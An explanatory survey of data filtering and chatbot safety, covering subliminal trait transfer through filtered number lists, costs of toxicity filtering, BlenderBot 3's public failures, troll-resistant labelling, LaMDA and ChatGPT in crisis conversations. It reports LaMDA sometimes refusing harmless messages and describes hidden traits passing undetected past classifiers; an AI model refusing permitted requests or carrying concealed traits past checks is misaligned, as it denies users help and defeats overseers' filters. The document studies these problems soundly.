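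van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment and added actors and politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered outputs, and a control student trained on numbers from a model with no special instruction. In the most striking case, a Qwen 2.5 student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

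The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a safety filter trained on crowdworkers' ratings couldn't learn to flag these lists, since nobody would rate a list of numbers as unsafe.

The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. It was also weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal. Training on numbers from a teacher that loved a politician also had the side effect of making students refuse less often to name a favourite politician. The control student refused in about 20–25% of its answers.

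Transfer depends heavily on how the teacher and student models are related. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base model as a condition of the original finding. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model. It adds that later work found transfer between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

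One proposed explanation also fits this pattern. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, an instruction such as "love owls" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) takes its title from this idea. A vector that represents "owls" in one model would probably represent something else in a model with differently organised activations.

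The cause is not settled. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The reproduction used LoRA, so it can't rule this out. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

Filtering for a specific trait has another weakness. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one, so a developer who tested only for the teacher's trait could miss the related one.

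When developers filter a model's replies and train the same model or a close relative on the rest, the new model may inherit a hidden fault from the original even if the filter removes every visible example of it. This matters less for LaMDA, because people wrote its filtered turns. The evidence so far comes mainly from teacher models in which researchers deliberately planted traits, so it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

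### What removing toxic text costs

Stricter filtering removes more of the text a model could learn from. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored C4 documents with Perspective API, removed those above a chosen threshold, and trained a new model for each threshold they tried. Before each test, they fine-tuned every model in the same way.

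Stricter filtering made the models less likely to generate toxic text but also worse at recognising it. Scores on questions unrelated to toxicity fell as well. The average question-answering score fell by 0.7% with a threshold of 0.9, which kept 95% of the documents, and by 2.7% with a threshold of 0.3, which kept 61%. Models were best at recognising toxicity when the researchers had removed the *least* toxic documents from their training data.

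The loss could partly come from having less data. But when the researchers removed 9% of documents for low quality, the average score rose by 2.5%, so quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Quality filtering also made the models generate more toxic text. Part of the reason is that the quality classifier rated books highly, even though they contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. If a developer filters for both safety and quality, as Google did for LaMDA, the two filters may therefore partly offset each other.

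Thresholds don't transfer easily between studies. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4 with a threshold of 0.5, while Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of its documents scored that high. Longpre's version of C4 still included pages with obscene words, which may explain some of the difference.

These experiments are from 2023, and the models are small by current standards. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that has seen toxic text is easier to correct later. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on the same amount of C4 text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, which made up from 0% to 25% of each model's data.

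The next table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. It gives their toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two replies.

| Correction after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
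|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4 before any correction, but less toxic after each type of correction. The difference was small with ordinary fine-tuning and large with steering. Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of their training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose when the share was higher.

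The proposed reason concerns how networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so their directions overlap. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, the researchers define its entanglement as the greatest overlap with any other concept:

$$\max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

In a very small network trained on artificial sequences, rare patterns in the data were more entangled with other patterns than common ones were. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on little toxic text can't suppress toxicity without disturbing other concepts. In line with this, simple classifiers trained on the OLMo models' activations identified toxic text more accurately when the models' training data included 4chan.

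Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23, and the other model's from 2.60 to 2.88. Medium steering allows a fairer comparison because it gave the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, close to the other model's. Its ToxiGen score was then 8.2, still far below the other model's 19.8. But this advantage disappeared on a second set of prompts, where the 4chan model scored 14.3 and the other model 13.3.

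The result is a reason to test all stages of training together before deciding which data to delete. It doesn't justify adding 4chan data to every dataset, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without steering.

### Rewriting unsafe replies instead of excluding them

Developers can also keep the difficult conversations and change only the replies, as BlenderBot's baked-in safety did. *GR-SAP* tested a modern version of this approach. An assistant wrote safety-related requests and answered them, and a safety classifier flagged the unsafe answers, usually fewer than 10%. The researchers either excluded the flagged examples or rewrote their answers to be safe. They then mixed the results into fine-tuning data for tasks such as mathematics and medical questions, so that one example in ten was a safety example.

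The figures below are the average percentage of harmful answers on four safety tests, after fine-tuning for five different tasks.

| Safety examples in the mix | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe answers excluded | 4.99 | 0.55 |
| Unsafe answers rewritten | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Excluding unsafe answers from Llama 3's training data barely reduced its harmful answers, while rewriting them cut its harmful answers by more than 90%. OLMo 2 was already safe enough that the choice between excluding and rewriting made almost no difference. Accuracy on the five tasks was about the same with either method.

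The researchers attribute the gain to the flagged requests being the hardest ones. Excluding them leaves mostly requests the assistant already handled well, which teach it little. The rewritten mix also used the hard requests more often, and they made up as much as half of its safety examples. Some of the gain may come from this extra training on them.

WildGuard, the classifier that judged the final answers, misses some harmful text, so the improvement could be somewhat smaller than it looks.

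Adding safety data can also make a model's answers more harmful. Llama 3's share of harmful answers rose from 6.28% to 31.6% when BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, replaced the assistant's own examples. For Llama 3 fine-tuned on school mathematics, raising the share of *GR-SAP*'s safety examples from 10% to 30% increased harmful answers on one test from 0.86% to 8.07%.

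## Public deployments: what users found

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the conversations and the training data. When developers release a chatbot to the public, users decide what to talk about, and some try to make it fail.

### BlenderBot 3 goes online

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and could recall what a user had told it earlier. The technical report *BlenderBot 3* describes several layers of protection:

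- Meta fine-tuned the model on conversations in which a speaker recovers gracefully after saying something offensive.
- The safety classifier and keyword list screened both sides of the conversation.
- Separate checks looked for signs of self-harm and for medical topics such as covid, and triggered stock messages written for those cases.
- Users could give any reply a thumbs down and choose a reason, such as "rude / inappropriate". The chatbot then apologised.

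Only user reports could catch what the other layers had missed, and only after someone had read the reply. The technical report includes examples of replies that got past the filter.

Before the full launch, Meta advertised the site to a limited number of people. These users flagged about 15 of the large model's 9,197 replies (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate.

### The first weekend

Users and reporters found failures in Meta's chatbot within three days. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) describes screenshots from a Wall Street Journal reporter in which the chatbot claimed that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". It also asked one user for offensive jokes. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) adds that the chatbot claimed to be a plumber and gave contradictory opinions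 of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative".

The classifier may have missed the quoted replies because they contain no slurs or threats. Meta had trained it mainly to recognise abuse, and a false claim about an election is not abuse. The remark about wealthy Jews presents an old stereotype as a statistical claim, a kind of harm that such classifiers often miss. The screenshots don't show how the classifier scored these replies, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

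Some of the opinions may have come from the web. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *BlenderBot3 on Zuckerberg* (2022) quotes the chatbot telling the BBC that Zuckerberg's company "exploits people for money", and notes that it searches the internet before answering. Only the output filter might stop a claim that the chatbot finds on a web page during a conversation, because data filtering can't remove it.

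Reporters compared the launch with that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it denied the Holocaust. But Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* points out that BlenderBot 3 did not learn from its users in real time. Hostile users could provoke a bad reply in their own conversations, but could not quickly retrain the model.

Meta kept the site open. Joelle Pineau, who managed its fundamental AI research, said the offensive replies were painful to see but that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. Meyer found this fair but warned that testing only in the United States could build an American bias into later versions.

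### Few flags, many failures

In a note added to the *BlenderBot 3* launch post, Pineau reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate. That is still about 290 replies, and a single screenshot is enough for a news story, so the low rate is compatible with the bad publicity.

Users also left most bad replies unreported. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Users flagged 0.10% of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate. When three crowdworkers voted on each message in a sample, they judged 1.1% of the replies inappropriate. If the sample was representative, about 30,000 of the 2.76 million replies were inappropriate, while users flagged fewer than 3,000. Some of those flags were doubtful, since crowdworkers rated 46% of the flagged replies as good.

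The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the deployed classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise.

| Share of replies considered inappropriate | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| By users | 0.099% | 0.104% |
| By crowdworkers | 0.59% | 2.4% |

Crowdworkers judged inappropriate replies to be four times as common in adversarial conversations as in non-adversarial ones, but users flagged replies at almost the same rate in both, so a developer who relied on user reports would have missed the difference. Users who try to get a chatbot to tell an offensive joke have little reason to report it when it does.

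From the crowdworkers' labels, an estimated 1.1% of the replies that reached users were unsafe. The average conversation contained about 12 replies, so if unsafe replies were spread evenly, about one conversation in eight would have included at least one. They probably clustered in fewer conversations. The classifier's recall can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many unsafe replies the classifier blocked. The estimate is also subject to the limits of majority voting.

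The rate also depends on who is using the chatbot. During the small advertising campaign before the launch, users triggered the safety classifier less often and talked less about Meta and divisive politics. After the news coverage, adversarial conversations became more common.

User reports are good evidence that a failure can happen, including one that nobody had thought to test for. But they don't reliably show how often it happens, because they leave out harms that users don't notice or don't report.

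### How errors reach the next model

Meta planned to train later models on these conversations, so a filter's mistakes could affect those models too. If the filter misses an offensive reply, that reply stays in the log and can become a training example. Running the same classifier over the log at the same threshold won't remove it. If the filter replaces a harmless reply with a change of subject, the next model may learn to avoid the original subject.

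Users are a larger source of toxic text than the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 10.3% of users' messages inappropriate, about nine times the chatbot's share. Users can also mislabel replies, for instance by giving an insult a thumbs up.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to learn from a mixture of helpful users and "trolls". They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe for Dinan and colleagues, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half the users were helpers with correct labels, and half were trolls. To make the task difficult, they trained a classifier on only 200 messages. They tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

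To find suspicious labels, they trained models on part of the data and had them predict the labels of the rest. One method removed each message whose label disagreed with the prediction. Another removed every message from a user whose labels disagreed too often. A third combined the two, removing the worst users entirely and then any suspicious messages from the others. A softer method gave each message *x* a trust score:

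$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}_{\text{others}}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, and the second term uses the average of *f* over the same user's other messages. Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. A doubtful label with an *f* of 0.6 scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, so the method keeps it. If they average 0.2, the label scores 0.4 and the method removes it.

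The table gives the classifier's error rate in percent, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally. The last row shows the error rate that would be possible if the researchers knew exactly which data to remove.

| Method | Helpers only | Trolls reverse 80% of labels | Trolls call everything safe | Trolls send only subtle abuse and call it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4 | 31 | 21 | 21 |
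| Remove suspicious messages | 5 | 19 | 20 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 20 | 38 |
| Remove both | 5 | 12 | 10 | 28 |
| Soft trust score | 4 | 15 | 17 | 30 |
| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Considering a user's whole record helped most when combined with a check on each message. Removing users outright often discarded too many correct labels, because even the trolls who reversed most labels got some right.

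When trolls sent only subtle abuse and labelled it safe, none of the methods beat ordinary training, and most made the classifier worse. The researchers suggest this was because the models had no correctly labelled examples of such abuse to learn from. This case is close to real chat logs, where nobody labels users' messages and any abuse in them counts as safe by default.

The researchers also tested the idea on 527 real user messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, using an existing safety classifier. Combining each message's score with the average for the same user identified bad messages better than using the message's score alone. The classifier had already been trained on clean labels, so this was an easier problem than learning from mislabelled data.

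All these methods treat disagreement with a model as a sign of bad faith or carelessness. Like automatic quality checks on raters, they could therefore discard sincere reports of harms the model doesn't detect. The study also trained each classifier only once, so it doesn't show whether errors would build up or be corrected over repeated rounds.

### BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues then used the real conversations to train an improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. They began with a reward model that predicted whether crowdworkers would consider a message good or bad. Trained on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, it was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose feedback looked unreliable raised its accuracy only to 82.0%, a much smaller gain than in the simulations. Its accuracy at separating safe from unsafe messages barely rose, from 79.4% to 79.7%.

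Crowdworkers' labels were far more useful than users' reactions. In a separate comparison, a reward model trained on fewer than 2,000 crowdworker labels was 82.5% accurate, while one trained on about 79,000 user reactions was 80.7% accurate. The comparison favours crowdworkers, since other crowdworkers supplied the correct answers, but it suggests that free user feedback is a poor substitute for careful rating.

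Xu and colleagues also updated the safety classifier by adding labelled messages from the deployment to its training data. This raised its F1 on the deployment data from 51.4% to 98.4%. The original classifier had scored 80.5% on the adversarial chatbot dialogues collected earlier. The comparison between the two versions puts the original at a disadvantage, because any unsafe reply in the logs was one it had already missed. The new score is also surprisingly high for a task on which people often disagree, and a test on conversations from a later period would be more convincing.

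The researchers say the new classifier performs similarly on older tests, but its F1 on the adversarial messages from Dinan and colleagues fell from 86.2% to 78.7%. Learning to catch what real users provoked may have weakened its ability to catch another kind of disguised abuse.

The next step was to train the dialogue model itself. The reward model sorted the chatbot's past replies into good and bad. Training made the good ones more likely and used a method called Cringe loss to make the bad ones less likely. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter version. The first column is the share of replies the reward model rated good, and the other two are the shares the updated safety classifier rated safe.

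| Training | Good | Safe in friendly conversations | Safe in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad replies from the deployment | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus one stock reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same, with varied stock replies | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

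Training on replies labelled good made the chatbot better overall but no safer. One explanation the researchers offer is that some of those replies were unsafe. If a classifier misses unsafe replies, the next model would be expected to learn from them in the same way. The researchers also note that the reward model measured many qualities besides safety.

The last three rows use baked-in safety, which Meta had set aside for BlenderBot 3. A model trained with a single stock reply used it far too often. Varying the reply to mention the subject helped, and so did penalising stock replies in safe conversations. However, the classifier that scored these models had also selected their unsafe training examples, so the near-perfect safety figures may be too high.

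For the full-size model, the researchers ran three rounds of training and excluded good examples from users who had also written unsafe messages. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%, and 0.4% inappropriate, down from 1.3%. They judged only replies to safe conversations, so these figures don't measure how the model responds to provocation.

In a public test, users flagged 0.07% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15% for BlenderBot 3 with the same updated classifier. The test covered 957 conversations. If the two models split these equally and the conversations were of the usual length, users flagged about four replies from BlenderBot 3x and nine from BlenderBot 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

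### LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen

Google released LaMDA more cautiously. In August 2022 it began letting small groups of Americans into AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out experimental models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Australians could register starting in October.

In the app's three narrow demonstrations, LaMDA could describe an imagined place, break a goal into smaller tasks, or talk about dogs while resisting attempts to change the subject. Google added filters for words and phrases that broke its policies, and users could rate a reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

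*Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen* (Chung, 2022) describes failures that remained in LaMDA after a year of internal testing and several safety improvements. Specialists hired to attack the model had found further harmful but subtle replies. LaMDA could still stereotype people by gender or cultural background, although an earlier version had scored 95% on Google's own safety test. It also sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it struggled to tell them from hostile ones. Chung, who headed Google Research in Australia, wrote that the protections had reduced the risk but "not eliminated it".

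Narrow demonstrations limit the harm a filter's mistakes can do, but developers also learn less from them. For example, someone chatting with LaMDA about dogs is unlikely to discover how it would respond to a person who mentions suicide.

### Long conversations with people in distress

ChatGPT has no such restriction, and many people use it for personal advice. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) after what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI trains its models to respond supportively to talk of self-harm and suggest sources of help. Classifiers then block replies that go against this training, with stricter protection for minors and logged-out users.

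OpenAI acknowledged failures in both ChatGPT's safety training and the classifier used to block harmful content. The safety training can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. The system had also sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

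A lower threshold could also block more supportive replies and leave a distressed person without a useful answer. The problem is harder when the danger becomes clear only over many messages. A question about medicine doses may look harmless on its own but alarming after an hour of talk about hopelessness.

OpenAI later worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI has since described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also noted that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

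In 2026, OpenAI reported on summaries that give ChatGPT safety-relevant context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. If these are relative gains, readers can't tell from them how many failures remain, because a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to 70% safe or from 70% to 97%.

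These results come from internal tests, not from counting the classifier's misses in live conversations. Counting those would require people to read a random sample of the replies that the classifier had passed, as crowdworkers did for BlenderBot 3. BlenderBot 3's users had agreed to share their conversations for research, but that is a much bigger request to make of someone talking to a chatbot about suicide.
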